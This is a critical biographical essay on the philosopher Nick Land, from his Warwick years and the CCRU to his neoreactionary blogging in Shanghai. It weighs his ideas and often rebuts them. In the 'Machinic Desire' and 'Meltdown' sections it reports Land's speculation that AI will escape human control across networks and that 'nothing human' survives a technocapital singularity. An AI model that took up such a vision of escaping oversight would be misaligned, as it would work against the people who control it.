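# Nick Land's career, from Warwick philosophy lecturer to Shanghai blogger

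## Essex, Warwick and the book on Bataille, to 1992

Nick Land (born 1962) is an English philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick from 1987 until he resigned in 1998, and who later wrote journalism, blogs, fiction and political theory from Shanghai. He published only one monograph as an academic. People now read him mostly because of accelerationism, the view that capitalism and technology drive a self-reinforcing process that we should speed up, or cannot stop. Others come to him through neoreaction, an anti-democratic current of blogs that he joined around 2012. Philosophers also read him because he taught two founders of speculative realism, a 2000s movement that tried to think about reality apart from human access to it. Vincent Le's *Philosophy's Dark Heir* calls him the movement's "chief forerunner". His editors write in *Fanged Noumena* (2011), his collected essays, that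 philosophers had more or less forgotten him within a few years of his departure, while artists and writers went on reading him.

### Kant's limit, and capitalism in Anti-Oedipus

Analytic philosophy, which emphasizes logic and the careful use of language, dominated British departments in the 1980s. Continental philosophy, the tradition that runs through Nietzsche, Heidegger, Bataille and Deleuze, was well established in only a few, including Essex and Warwick. Its practitioners mostly worked in phenomenology (the description of lived experience), critical theory (the Frankfurt School's critique of modern society) or deconstruction (Jacques Derrida's way of reading a text to show that the oppositions it relies on don't hold). Land disliked all three, and his complaint about each goes back to Immanuel Kant.

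Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that the mind supplies the forms, such as space, time and causation, in which anything can appear to us. He concluded that we can be sure in advance that every event we meet will have a cause, but that this certainty covers only appearances, which he called phenomena. We can know nothing of things in themselves, or noumena. Most later philosophers either accepted this limit or tried to show that reason itself had set it and could therefore comprehend what lay beyond it. Land wanted to cross it. He came to call the reality beyond it the Outside, and he thought of it as something that breaks in on human beings whether or not they can form a concept of it.

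His other main source was *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. They describe capitalism as a force of deterritorialization, meaning that it loosens people, goods and ideas from fixed social arrangements, as when peasants leave the land for wages or money replaces an inherited duty. Capitalism also puts up new barriers, such as nations, families and police, in a process they call reterritorialization. In one passage they ask whether a revolutionary should withdraw from the world market or push its movement further, and they lean towards the second, to "accelerate the process", a phrase they credit to Nietzsche. The advice takes up only a few lines of a long book, but much of Land's later work depends on taking it literally.

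### The Essex thesis

Land took his doctorate at the University of Essex in 1987, at 25, under David Farrell Krell, an American scholar and translator of Martin Heidegger. The thesis, *Heidegger's "Die Sprache im Gedicht" and the Cultivation of the Grapheme*, is about a 1953 essay by Heidegger on the Austrian poet Georg Trakl. (A grapheme is the smallest unit of writing.) Heidegger held that all of Trakl's poems come from one unspoken poem, and he found in them a soul walking away from a decayed humanity towards a gentler beginning for the West.

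Land thought this reading made Trakl, a poet of disintegration, respectable. He returned to the same Heidegger text in a later essay, "Narcissism and Dispersion", which the media theorist McKenzie Wark discusses in *On Nick Land* (2017). Wark writes that Heidegger, unlike Trakl, does not give in to delirium. Land accuses Heidegger of "the sterile hope of an ageing philosopher with Platonic instincts", the hope that Western civilization can escape its own dissolution. He sides with the poets who let the outside in through madness, addiction or plague. Wark reasonably objects that Europeans made up the savages and barbarians who carry the outside into these poems, so a philosopher who follows them may never get outside European thought.

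### "Kant, Capital, and the Prohibition of Incest" (1988)

Warwick hired Land in 1987 to teach continental philosophy. Within about a year he published his first important essay, *Kant, Capital, and the Prohibition of Incest* (Land, 1988), in *Third Text*, a journal of art and postcolonial criticism. The essay begins with South Africa, where the apartheid government wanted to keep black labour close at hand but black voters far away, so it assigned black South Africans to nominally self-governing "homelands", or bantustans. Land argues that the whole world works this way, and that the Third World is the product of a successful bantustan policy that rich countries have pursued piecemeal and largely unconsciously.

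Land takes his economic reasoning from Marx. Wage labour began when landlords and states violently drove people off the land they lived on, and workers who earn no more than the cost of staying alive will tend to revolt against the market. Rulers of rich countries therefore pay their own workers more than that, through what Land calls welfare capitalism, and buy labour at the lower market price elsewhere. National borders keep the resulting anger and political instability abroad.

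Land then turns to marriage, which explains his title. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss had interpreted the prohibition of incest as a rule of exchange that requires men to give up the women of their own group and marry outside it. On this view, marriage and trade begin as one system that ties strangers together. Land argues that if capitalism had followed this rule fully, trade with the whole world would have brought marriage with the whole world, and nations and male family lines would have dissolved. Instead, goods and labour crossed borders but kinship and citizenship did not, and the nation became a group whose members marry each other. He calls this halfway condition "inhibited synthesis", where synthesis means the joining of things that differ.

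Land turns to Kant here because Kant also uses the word "synthesis". Knowledge is analytic if it only unpacks what reason already contains, and synthetic if it adds something. It is a priori if we have it before experience, and a posteriori if it comes after. Earlier philosophers had treated all a priori knowledge as analytic and all synthetic knowledge as a posteriori. Kant insisted that knowledge could be synthetic and a priori, and so both new and certain. Land says that to get this combination, Kant had to fix in advance the form that anything foreign must take to reach us. That form works like a price, since a thing without one cannot enter the market. Kant lets in the unknown, which the closed societies of the Middle Ages tried to keep out, but he controls the terms on which it enters. On this account, the aim of Enlightenment is "to touch the other without vulnerability".

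Land reads the rest of Kant's system in the same way. He matches the first *Critique* with the commodity and the second, on morality, with imperial law, because its commands bind every rational being and permit no discussion. He matches the third, on beauty, with war. In it, Kant describes the pleasure we feel when nature fits our understanding although nothing guaranteed that it would, and Land interprets this pleasure as a conqueror's exultation.

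The editors of *Fanged Noumena* defend Land's comparison of Kant's philosophy with colonial trade by arguing that the two share a structure, in which the question of where new knowledge comes from repeats the question of where continual growth will come from. They also find in it an early version of Quentin Meillassoux's attack on "correlationism", the assumption that whatever exists must correspond to a subject. But the comparison shows only a likeness, because Land never shows that colonial trade gave Kant his ideas or that the ideas helped the trade. A defender of Kant could also object that a colony loses by unequal terms, whereas a thing in itself loses nothing when we perceive it in space. Land is too generous when he says that Kant avoided overtly promoting racism, since Kant's lectures on physical geography rank the white race above the others.

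The conclusions are far-left. Land argues that wars of national liberation cannot succeed because each new state rejoins the system it fought. He wants "a radical international socialism" that would do away with nations, and he calls nationality laws and immigration controls proto-fascist. Women are to lead the revolution, he argues, because descent through fathers gives them no ancestry to defend, and so no stake in the nation. He finds the philosopher Luce Irigaray too nostalgic and pacifist, prefers the novelist Monique Wittig, who wrote of women at war, and says that defeating a modern state requires escalating violence "without limit". In the last sentence, he calls for "new Amazons in our midst".

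Land wants feminists to extend, rather than criticize, the forces that patriarchy and capital have set loose, until nobody can contain them again. In 1988 the agents are women and migrants. Replacing them with markets and machines brings the argument close to Land's position of the 1990s. Wark thinks Land began to retreat almost at once, since he never followed through on the Amazons and went back to attacking Kant from inside Western philosophy.

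The idea of a form that captures whatever comes before it also runs through "After the Law", another early essay, where Land defines judgment as the "subsumption of a case under a principle". In December 2026 Harry Rawlinson, of the law schools at Bristol and Exeter, posted a paper asking whether legal interpretation must flatten the individual case in this way. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Rawlinson on Nick Land's Transcendental-Materialist Jurisprudence* (2026), he answers that it need not, because judges and interpreters can produce principles locally, out of the cases themselves.

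### The Thirst for Annihilation (1992)

Land's only monograph from these years is on Georges Bataille (1897–1962), the French librarian, novelist and theorist of sacrifice. Its copyright page gives 1992, and the Portobello Bookshop lists 2 July of that year. Urbanomic, which later published Land's collected essays, dates the book to 1991 on its author page, possibly because its Library of Congress number begins with 91.

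Bataille's economics starts from the sun, which gives out energy and gets nothing back. Living things on Earth take in more of it than they need to survive. They can put the surplus into growth for a while, but growth has limits, and then they must spend what remains without profit, in luxury, sex, festivals or war. Bataille thought ordinary economics covers only a small part of this because it studies scarcity. His main example is the Aztecs, who fought wars to take prisoners and cut out their hearts to keep the sun burning. In *The Thirst for Annihilation* (1992), Land condenses Bataille's theory into a few propositions. He calls life "a pause on the energy path" and says production only delays loss. He also says that anything useful is useful for something else, and that this chain can end only in an expenditure that serves nothing.

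The Earth does radiate roughly as much energy into space as it receives, but this implies nothing about what living creatures want. Land connects the two through a line of thinkers who turned Kant's unknowable thing in itself into a drive. Schopenhauer identified it with a blind will beneath all appearances, which he thought we should renounce. Nietzsche kept the idea of the will but didn't think we should renounce it. Freud placed such forces in the unconscious, and Bataille, as Land reads him, treated the thing in itself as impersonal death. Land therefore takes the thirst of the title to be the sun's own movement passing through human bodies, rather than a private morbidity, and he calls the philosophy that accepts this "libidinal materialism". Its rules forbid appeals to free will, moralizing, and any trace of human personality in the account of nature.

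"Virulent nihilism", from the subtitle, is Land's term for what such a philosophy does to its readers. Nihilism usually treats nothing as a lack of value. Land calls this nothing zero and describes it as "immensity and fate", a continuity without boundaries into which every separate thing dissolves. He insists that it is neither a lack nor even a concept. Derrida's followers might object that an atheist remains tied to the God he denies. Land replies that the death of God changes what denial means, and compares the "a-" in atheism to a collapsing dam. He calls the nihilism virulent because it spreads by contact. Bataille used "communication" for moments such as laughter, sex and sacrifice, when the boundary between one being and another gives way. Land wanted his prose to have that effect, so he included first-person confessions, scraps of verse and a headache at half past three in the morning.

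Triple Ampersand's *Skeletal Frameworks Against Abject Rot* (2020) draws the most damaging objection from Land's own sources. Deleuze and Guattari say that every deterritorialization brings a reterritorialization. If so, a philosopher who dissolves the human subject without a plan for what should follow may only make way for a more despotic version of that subject.

Land is inconsistent about capitalism in the book. He sometimes describes capital as a miser that can only hoard, and dismisses deconstruction by comparing it to capital, "managed and reluctant change". Elsewhere he calls capital and critique two names for metamorphosis itself. In a passage that Lyddon quotes in *notes towards an accelerationist theology*, he goes further and says that capitalism has never existed as an achieved system, because political intervention has always been "restraining the more nihilistic potentialities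 of competition". In 1988 he had instead treated capital as the restraint, holding back a wider mixing of peoples.

Land also attacks his own profession in the book, which lists him as a lecturer in continental philosophy. He takes the charge from Schopenhauer, who argued that because the state pays professors, they test a new system against religion and government policy before asking whether it is true. Land adds that academic debate pacifies people by admitting manageable disagreements and putting off their consequences for ever. "Scholars do not write to be read, but to be measured", he says, and he describes Derrida as perhaps "our Hegel", a man who rescues the tradition by pretending to wound it. In the preface he mocks academics who turn Bataille into career material, and he counts his own book among the offenders. The book is indeed learned, with volume and page references to Bataille's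 *Oeuvres Complètes* and a first chapter that moves quickly from Kant to Derrida.

Routledge advertised the book as the first in English to respond to Bataille, overlooking Michèle Richman's *Reading Georges Bataille* (1982). Reviews were slow to appear. *Radical Philosophy* included Land in its reviews for Autumn 1993, and *Parallax* reviewed the book in 1996 (Segal, Keane and Smith, *Book reviews*). Routledge still prints the praise from *Parallax*, which called the book "genre-busting without being merely interdisciplinary" and recommended it to anyone who wants to have fun thinking. As late as 2015, Stephen Overy wrote in the introduction to his Newcastle doctoral thesis, *The genealogy of Nick Land's anti-anthropocentric philosophy*, that no systematic treatment of Land's work existed.

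### Teaching at Warwick

In Prospect's *Nick Land* (2017), a former doctoral student describes what Land was like as a supervisor. The student was 24 when they met and Land about four years older, which puts the meeting around 1990. The student thought Land was "not cut out for teaching" and seemed immature even to someone in his twenties, but found that he made philosophy exciting and could clarify a problem with an offhand remark. Land thought Nietzsche was funny, and was aghast to hear that his student found the books a chore.

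Staff at Warwick read from work in progress every month. Land called his first talk "Putting the Rat back Into Rationality". He proposed looking at death from the perspective of the rats that carried the Black Death into Europe, treating it as a swarm encircling the world, without location or individuals, rather than as an event that happens to one person at one time. An older professor asked how to place this description within human experience. Land answered that human experience was worth studying, but no more than the experience of sea slugs, and that he did not see "why it should receive any special priority".

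The professor had asked a Kantian question, since Kant held that a description must fit the forms of human experience to count as knowledge. Land rejected that requirement in his reply, and the same rejection shapes his book on Bataille. This leaves him with a difficulty, because when he tells colleagues how a plague looks to rats, he is still a human being imagining it.

The memoirist was recalling these exchanges after a quarter of a century, and in light of Land's later politics, which he detests. He writes that Land already loathed the language of human rights and wanted to debunk the idea of a common humanity. The 1988 essay partly supports this. In it, Land attacked universal moral law as a set of orders imposed by an empire, but he did so on behalf of the people who had to obey them.

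## Cybernetic theory, the CCRU and the departure from Warwick, 1993 to the early 2000s

In his 1992 book on Bataille, Land described desire as solar energy passing through human bodies. By the time the book came out, he was already giving the sun's role to commerce and machines. He took the mechanism for this from cybernetics, the study of how systems control themselves, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s.

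### Positive feedback

A thermostat uses negative feedback to correct departures from a set temperature, turning the heating off when a room gets too warm and on when it gets too cold. Positive feedback makes departures bigger. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, for example, it picks up the sound coming out, which is amplified again and soon becomes a howl. Land thought commerce and technology amplify each other in the same way. Trade pays for better machines, the machines make trade faster and cheaper, and the profit pays for even better machines.

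Wiener preferred negative feedback because it keeps systems stable. Land and the cultural theorist Sadie Plant reversed his preference in "Cyberpositive", which they first presented in 1992 at a symposium on drug culture. In *Renegade Academia* (1999), a long report on Land's circle, the music journalist Simon Reynolds writes that Plant and Land welcomed the tendency of markets to create disorder and break down control. Plant told him that left-wing criticism of capitalism "wasn't ever going to get anywhere". Marx had said that capitalism sweeps away the past, and she and Land began to think, "Maybe it should sweep away faster".

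In "Circuitries" (1992), Land argues that runaway processes wreck themselves only in short bursts, when they get larger without becoming anything new. A long-range process survives, he says, because it redesigns itself as it grows. His examples are Nietzsche's will to power, Freud's death drive and the "dissipative structures" of the chemist Ilya Prigogine. Only Prigogine's structures are an established physical phenomenon, and they give his argument little support. The rolling cells in a pan of heated oil, for instance, keep their pattern only while the stove is on. Land kept Bataille's taste for destruction but dropped his insistence that growth runs into limits.

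### "Machinic Desire" (1993)

Land opens the essay with a scene from the film *Blade Runner* in which an examiner tests whether a suspect is a replicant, an artificial human who passes as a real one. The examiner asks the suspect about his mother, and the suspect shoots him. Land sides with the replicants against what he calls the human security system, the institutions and habits that hold back technology and commerce to protect humanity. It includes the state, the family and the individual self, because each maintains a boundary. Its one law is that "the outside must pass by way of the inside", an idea Land had already criticized in Kant in 1988.

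Land gets his psychology from Freud, who thought that the nervous system works by negative feedback to get rid of stimulation, and that we feel pleasure when it succeeds. But in 1920, to explain why traumatized people keep returning to what hurt them, Freud proposed a death drive that pulls living things back towards inorganic matter. Land accepts the drive but thinks it leads forward, to machines. He says that someone who always wants more has become part of a positive feedback loop. He thinks it is a mistake to call this greed, and gives the example of a financier trying to double $10 billion, which he considers as impersonal as anything could be.

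Land concludes that what we take for the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent ...", which has to assemble itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. His model comes from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who suggested that life began in clay. On this theory, crystals in the clay copied their own patterns, and selection among them produced the parts of DNA. The DNA then began to copy itself without the clay. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought a similar change was now under way, from DNA to machines. In Land's version, companies, laboratories and shoppers play the role of the clay.

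The comparison shows how something could grow inside a host that never meant to produce it. It doesn't show why the invader should come from the future, since DNA arose without any influence from its descendants. Land seems to mean the phrase literally, and Matthew d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* calls the idea of time behind it "near-mystical". A cautious reader can find a partial version of the idea in ordinary finance. Investors lend money now against profits they expect in 20 years, so a picture of the future affects what people build today. This doesn't require anything to travel back in time, because the expectation exists in the present and may be wrong.

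In 1988 Land had called for a radical international socialism. By this point he dismissed socialism as nostalgia and wanted "ever more uninhibited marketization". He saw no special part for women and migrants to play, because "the forces of production are going for the revolution on their own".

### "Meltdown" (1994)

Land presented *Meltdown* in May 1994 at Virtual Futures, a cyberculture conference that Warwick postgraduates organized. The text consists of short bursts of slang, slogans and science fiction. At one point Land casts the reader as a Los Angeles prostitute who has just shot three policemen. Robin Mackay and Ray Brassier, who edited his collected essays, see *Meltdown* as part of a break in his work. In their *Editors' Introduction* they say that his earlier attacks on philosophy still followed academic norms, whereas texts like this one obliterate them.

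Land argues in *Meltdown* that a self-reinforcing process began in the Renaissance, when new methods of calculation and ocean shipping combined with trade. In his account, empires from Napoleon's to the Soviet Union tried to contain this process, but it outlasted them. It ends in a "technocapital singularity", the point at which markets and machines, each improving the other, escape human control. Land describes this as markets learning "to manufacture intelligence", and says that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

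Much AI research in the 1980s went into expert systems, for which programmers wrote down the rules that a specialist follows. Land called this "formalist" AI and thought it too confined to matter. He expected AI to come instead from connectionism, which uses neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the links between many simple units. He said such systems would be "explosive and opportunistic" and that nobody would be able to predict their behaviour. Connectionism already had many supporters, but few philosophers were backing it in 1994. As he predicted, today's leading systems are neural networks, and their makers often can't say in advance what they will do. He also expected AI to break out across networks and elude the people who theorized about it, but so far large companies have built it on purpose, at enormous expense.

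Land also dated the thresholds of the process to 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half the one before, from 256 years down to 1, so the series can never get past 2012. Land calls this a logistic curve, but a logistic curve levels off, while his keeps accelerating.

The next date on Land's list was 1996, but no upheaval of the kind he described happened that year. The list had four dates in its last eight years, so at least one was likely to fall near a major event. A sympathetic reader could point to the financial crisis of 2008, or to 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and helped to start the present AI boom. One of Land's colleagues remembered him in the early 1990s predicting the next crash in world markets from the timing of earlier ones, and told Reynolds that it "smacked of an infatuation with the power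 of numbers".

Land's predictions about the world economy were more accurate. In *Meltdown* he expects growth in China and the Pacific to end the worldwide bantustan policy he described in his 1988 essay, and rich countries to respond with protectionist panic and decaying welfare states. His prediction that rebels would take over the universities from below has not come true.

### The CCRU

The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit formed around Plant at Warwick in October 1995. She had been Land's partner and co-author. She was lecturing in cultural studies at Birmingham and thinking of leaving academia when Warwick offered her a research fellowship and the prospect of her own centre. Many of her Birmingham students came with her. Reynolds describes a first year of reading groups, lectures, a seminar called Afro-Futures and a journal, *\*\*\*Collapse*.

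The year led up to Virtual Futures 96, the first of the conferences that the unit organized entirely by itself. The unit advertised it as an "antidisciplinary event" and put DJ sets between talks by speakers including the theorist Manuel De Landa and the novelist Pat Cadigan. According to Mackay, quoted in Wikipedia's article on Land, Land lay on the floor "croaking into a mic" during one session while Mackay played jungle records. Jungle, the fast breakbeat music of the British rave scene, mattered a good deal to the group, and Land told Reynolds that "the musical model is really key to us".

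Warwick had expected the unit to do something like internet studies, but its students were mixing philosophy with neurology, bacteriology and chaos theory, and examiners didn't know what to do with their work. One member of the philosophy department asked what neurology had to do with capitalism. Plant resigned unexpectedly in March 1997 to write full time. The university decided to wind the unit down, and Land became director for its last official year. In October 1997 the group held its Virotechnics conference 35 miles away in Wolverhampton, then moved into an office above the Body Shop in Leamington Spa.

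Several members later became better known than the unit. Mark Fisher finished a Warwick doctorate on "cybernetic theory-fiction" in 1999, according to the London Review of Books, and wrote *Capitalist Realism* (2009), which sold more than 50,000 copies. Steve Goodman makes music as Kode9 and founded the record label Hyperdub. When Reynolds met Anna Greenspan, she explained that the Earth's core and human blood both contain iron, and that the aim was to "hook up" with the core. She later became a philosopher of technology.

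### Theory-fiction, hyperstition and the number diagrams

Theory-fiction is writing that makes philosophical claims in the form of fiction, or mixes the two so that they can't be separated. The CCRU's main example is its invented scientist, Professor D. C. Barker, whom the group interviewed in "Barker Speaks" (1999). Barker teaches that the cosmos is a record of traumas, and the same patterns recur in metals, oceans, markets and drum breaks. Reynolds suggested that Barker was an imaginary mentor. Land said he was reluctant to call him imaginary, since the group had learned "vastly more" from him than from real teachers.

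The form lets an author try out an idea without having to prove it, but it also makes the idea hard to argue with. Judith Williamson, a cultural historian who quarrelled with the group in public, complained that the group used concepts from the physical sciences as metaphors while denying that they were metaphors. This criticism is fair to Barker but less fair to the account of positive feedback, because reinvested profit does compound.

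A hyperstition is a fiction that helps make itself real by being believed and acted on. *Hyperstition Myth Science Cyclops*, which credits the term to the CCRU, emphasizes the feedback loop, in which a story changes what people do and their actions make the story more believable. William Gibson, for example, coined "cyberspace" in his fiction in the early 1980s, before most people had used a network. Programmers and investors read him, borrowed the word and set out to build something that fit it.

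Sociologists already had the self-fulfilling prophecy, as when a rumour that a bank will fail makes its customers withdraw their money. Hyperstition extends this to stories that nobody at first presented as true. It is also the most sensible way to read Land's idea of an invasion from the future, since a story about an intelligent machine can inspire people to build one. But hyperstition is easy to confirm in hindsight, because we remember Gibson and forget the many novelists whose inventions nobody built.

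The number diagrams are the hardest part of the CCRU's work to defend, and they came up again in a television discussion in 2025. Reynolds saw one called the Barker Scale, a spiral with the numbers from nine down to one running across it. The group built it with two techniques from occult numerology. Digital reduction adds the digits of a number repeatedly until a single digit is left, so 1996 gives 25, which gives 7. Triangular numbering adds all the whole numbers up to a given number, so 4 gives 10, which reduces to 1. Reynolds thought the members sincerely believed that the diagram was "on a par with the secret of the universe".

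Digital reduction only finds the remainder after dividing by nine, and it does so because we count in tens. In base eight, 1996 reduces to 1. Land might not have minded, because Mackay and Brassier say he was interested in numbering as a technology, like the arbitrary layout of a keyboard, and deliberately avoided mathematics. But we can't learn much about metals or oceans from a diagram of how we write numbers. Plant wouldn't follow the group into what Reynolds calls numerical mysticism, and disliked being cast as "the sensible, conservative one".

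### Why Land left Warwick

The CCRU said that its work embarrassed the philosophy department and that the department got rid of it. Fisher, more mildly, thought the department's strategy was to wait for the unit to die. In *Simon's interview with CCRU (1998)*, a shorter version of his report, Reynolds quotes a November 1997 message from the group. In it, the group wrote that the CCRU was the name of a door in the philosophy department, where the official view was that it "does not, has not, and will never exist".

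Officially, the CCRU never existed, because Plant left before the paperwork was complete. It nevertheless had students, seminars and an office 50 metres from that of Andrew Benjamin, the department's director of graduate studies. Benjamin told Reynolds that there was no conspiracy and called the matter "so pedestrian". A new research centre had to go through several committees and get an outside body to oversee its standards. He said the unit would have survived if Plant had stayed, and admitted to "mixed feelings" about what she and Land were doing.

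Land had his own lectureship, so this explanation of what happened to the unit doesn't account for his departure. Goodman said that Land effectively had to resign to attend Virotechnics, because the department had scheduled a seminar for the same time at which he was to explain the group's research. Reynolds also reports that British departments periodically submit their publications for assessment, and that Land felt obliged to resign from the end of the academic year because his recent work didn't count as philosophy. *The New Yorker* wrote simply that he lost his job.

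The list of sources in Land's collected essays supports Reynolds's account. From 1994 to 1997 Land published one piece in a critical reader on Nietzsche, but the rest appeared in places such as *Architectural Design*, *Body & Society*, an art catalogue and the CCRU's own journals. A department could push out a lecturer with this record without anyone plotting against him. Benjamin's account and Reynolds's are therefore compatible, and the hostility that Benjamin half admits is enough to explain the CCRU's story of persecution.

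Most sources, including his editors and an Australian National University seminar notice, date Land's resignation from Warwick to 1998. A biography on the Incredible Machines conference website lists him at Warwick until 1999. The CCRU continued outside the university, and the papers that Urbanomic republished date from 1997 to 2003.

Land had a breakdown in the early 2000s, according to Wikipedia, while a former student of his wrote in Prospect that he disappeared around the turn of the century. The Paris End reports that some people blame amphetamines and others blame the corporate university. Land moved to Shanghai some time in the 2000s.

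### Fisher's criticism

Fisher still admired Land after returning to the left himself. "Land was our Nietzsche", he wrote in *Terminator vs Avatar*, an essay in Urbanomic's anthology *#Accelerate*, in a passage that This Cage Is Worms reproduces. He thought Land's attacks on comfortable academic Marxists were still right, but he also argues in the essay that Land got capitalism wrong by misreading Deleuze and Guattari.

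Land treats the barriers that Deleuze and Guattari called reterritorialization as a security system outside capitalism, which capitalism will eventually throw off. Fisher replies that capitalism can't do without these barriers or discard its human face. He adds that in practice giant companies dominate capitalism and suppress markets. He could have learned this at the CCRU, since Plant told Reynolds that the group had taken the idea of capitalism as a system of "antimarkets" from De Landa. In "Machinic Desire", however, Land hardly distinguishes capital from the market.

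Fisher's reading of Deleuze and Guattari is better than Land's, but Land knew that he was departing from them. In "Circuitries" he quotes their remark that capitalism is more than a cybernetic machine and calls it "almost Hegelian in its preposterous humanism". His reply about capitalism itself is that it is "not an essence but a tendency". On this view, nations, families and monopolies belong to its early stages, and "Only proto-capitalism has ever been critiqued". Land later repeated the point in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, where he called mankind capital's "temporary host, not its master".

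No fact about capitalism as it exists could count against this reply, because any surviving barrier can be taken to show only that the process has further to go. Fisher, by contrast, offered evidence, writing in *A social and psychic revolution of almost inconceivable magnitude* (2013) that a listener who tuned to the most up-to-date radio station would hear nothing that could not have come from the 1990s. Land could answer that he had been forecasting machines and markets, and that pop music is irrelevant, but he had told Reynolds that any theorist without a real place for music ends up with "one-dimensional melancholia".

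## Journalism and blogs in Shanghai, early 2000s to 2022

Fisher was thinking mainly of Britain when he complained that culture had stopped producing anything new. By then Land had lived for years in Shanghai, which opened its first metro line in 1993 and had the world's longest network by 2010. He took the city as proof that modernity had slowed only in the West.

### China and the Expo guide

Accounts of Land's move to China differ. The ANU seminar notice implies that he went straight there after leaving academia in 1998, but the CCRU carried on for several years after that, and by some accounts he lived in Taiwan first. The earliest firm date comes from Triple Ampersand's contributor note, which lists him as an editor at Urbanatomy from 2006. Urbanatomy published English-language magazines and city guides, mostly for foreigners living in China, and paid Land to write and edit.

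The most ambitious result was *The Shanghai World Expo Guide 2010*. Wark thinks it was perhaps "not much more than work for hire", but finds in it a short history of modernity told through world's fairs. At the Paris fair of 1937, the Soviet and Nazi pavilions offered totalitarian cures for a decadent age. In Brussels in 1958, intellectuals objected that the love of technology could not survive the atom bomb. Land treats postmodernism as an "expression of European civilizational anguish" and has the confidence of the early fairs return in Shanghai in 2010. Wark points out that Land skips Japan, which stayed optimistic about technology for decades after the war.

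In the guide, Land praises Deng Xiaoping and Liu Shaoqi as China's "wisest leaders" and calls Mao a "modernist master-planner", though he faults Marxist communism for overreaching. A Chinese state publisher issued the book, so these compliments are weak evidence of what he thought of the Party. But he was enthusiastic about Chinese growth before he took the job. In "Meltdown" he had contrasted China's "Tao-drenched Special Economic Zones" with a guilt-ridden Western left.

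Wark mainly objects that Land had come to support a new version of what he once attacked. In 1988 Land condemned countries that traded with the whole world while keeping foreigners out, and China in 2010 was doing much the same. Shanghai is also an awkward example of bottom-up change, since the Party decided in 1990 to build the towers of Pudong on what was mostly farmland. China's economic growth also slowed, from more than 10% in 2010 to about 3% in 2022.

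### Urban Future and Outside in

Land started the blog Urban Future in 2011 on the website of *That's Shanghai*, an English-language listings magazine. He wrote there about cities, Chinese development and theories of time, and published "The Dark Enlightenment", the essay series that made him known on the right.

His other blog, Outside in, began in early 2013. Many people call it Xenosystems, after its address, xenosystems.net. Land wrote it for other neoreactionaries, and his subjects were artificial intelligence, race, the neoreactionaries' quarrels and the collapse he expected in the West. Compact, an American political magazine, connects this burst of writing with Barack Obama's re-election in November 2012. Land thought Obama's second term was the high point of "sacralized progressivism". Outside in went offline in 2022, and readers now depend on archived copies.

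### "The Dark Enlightenment" (2012)

Land published *The Dark Enlightenment* in ten instalments from March 2012. He begins with a 2009 debate among libertarians in which the investor Peter Thiel wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." Land wants to explain why, and he takes most of his material from the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe and the American programmer Curtis Yarvin, who blogged as Mencius Moldbug.

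Hoppe compares a king to the owner of a house and an elected politician to a temporary caretaker. Both exploit the people under them, but the owner has a reason to look after the property, while the caretaker has only a few years to use it before a rival moves in. Land adds that a government's enemies can use anything it leaves behind against it: "Best, then, to destroy what cannot be stolen." Politicians win elections by promising voters other people's money, so the state grows whichever party is in power. Land equates civilization with falling time preference, the economists' term for how much more people care about the present than the future, and concludes that democracy is nearly the opposite of civilization.

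Land's example is Greece, where voters could spend freely because the euro let their government borrow at nearly German interest rates. Rates would normally have risen as a warning. But private investors set those rates, with their own money at stake, and they misjudged Greece for years. The example therefore doesn't support Land's argument, which needed a case in which voters suppressed the market's warning.

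Hoppe's comparison also makes kings sound more careful than they were. Philip II of Spain expected to leave his kingdom to his son, yet he defaulted on his debts four times, largely because of his wars. When people point out that most rich countries are democracies, Land replies that industry came first and democracy feeds on it. He compares crediting democracy with the wealth to associating cancer with vitality because only living things get cancer. This answers a simple correlation, but in a more careful 2019 study, the economist Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues followed countries through their transitions to democracy and estimated that democracy raised income per person by about 20% over 25 years.

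To explain why nearly everyone defends democracy, which he considers destructive, Land borrows Yarvin's idea of the Cathedral, a name for universities, media and civil service seen as one progressive establishment. Yarvin argued that progressive politics is a form of Protestantism without God. On his account, it descends from the radical Puritans of the English Civil War through New England, and America's military victories spread it across the world. He calls the atheist biologist Richard Dawkins a Calvinist because Dawkins trusts that moral opinion improves over time, much as Puritans trusted in Providence. Land infers that the Cathedral treats objections to democracy and equality as heresies, so nobody in a respectable position will raise them.

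An idea's religious ancestry doesn't tell us whether it is true or good. Quakers and evangelicals led the campaign against slavery, but the case against slavery doesn't depend on their theology. Wark makes a different objection, that the Cathedral designed and built the internet, where Land was predicting the Cathedral's decline. Land was also careless with evidence about the tradition he thought the Cathedral had suppressed. He copied a set of anti-democratic quotations attributed to the American founders from a reader's comment, and soon had to add a note that the Benjamin Franklin quotation probably dated from 1992. The one he attributes to Thomas Jefferson is also spurious.

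The last step uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between voice, which means complaining to an organization, and exit, which means leaving it. Land thinks voice is useless in a democracy, because more political participation only means more politics. He prefers Yarvin's "neo-cameralism", in which a state is a company that owns a country. Shareholders choose a chief executive, and residents are customers who can move to a competitor if they dislike the service. Land's formula is "No voice, free exit." Yarvin's nearest examples were the Prussia of Frederick the Great, Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai. In a critical essay, The Point explained the appeal by saying that people who feel stuck will listen to anyone with a detailed plan for getting out.

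Nothing in neo-cameralism protects residents' freedom to leave. Land agrees with Yarvin that a constitution has only as much authority as the sovereign allows, and that nobody can make the state do anything, so nobody can make it let people go. A neo-cameralist could reply that a state that traps its customers will never attract new ones, but a state may care more about keeping the ones it has. East Germany built a wall in 1961 because it was losing skilled workers to West Germany. In the spring of 2022, Shanghai confined about 25 million people, including Land, for roughly two months, and they had no vote and could not leave.

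Voice, or political participation, also turned out to be stronger than Land expected. Compact observes that a coalition much like the neoreactionary one came close to power in Washington through elections. Land told the magazine that he had gone "back to the drawing board" since Donald Trump's return to office, and said, "I can't pretend that there's some kind of prophetic vindication in it at all."

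### Race, the alt-right and the New Centre

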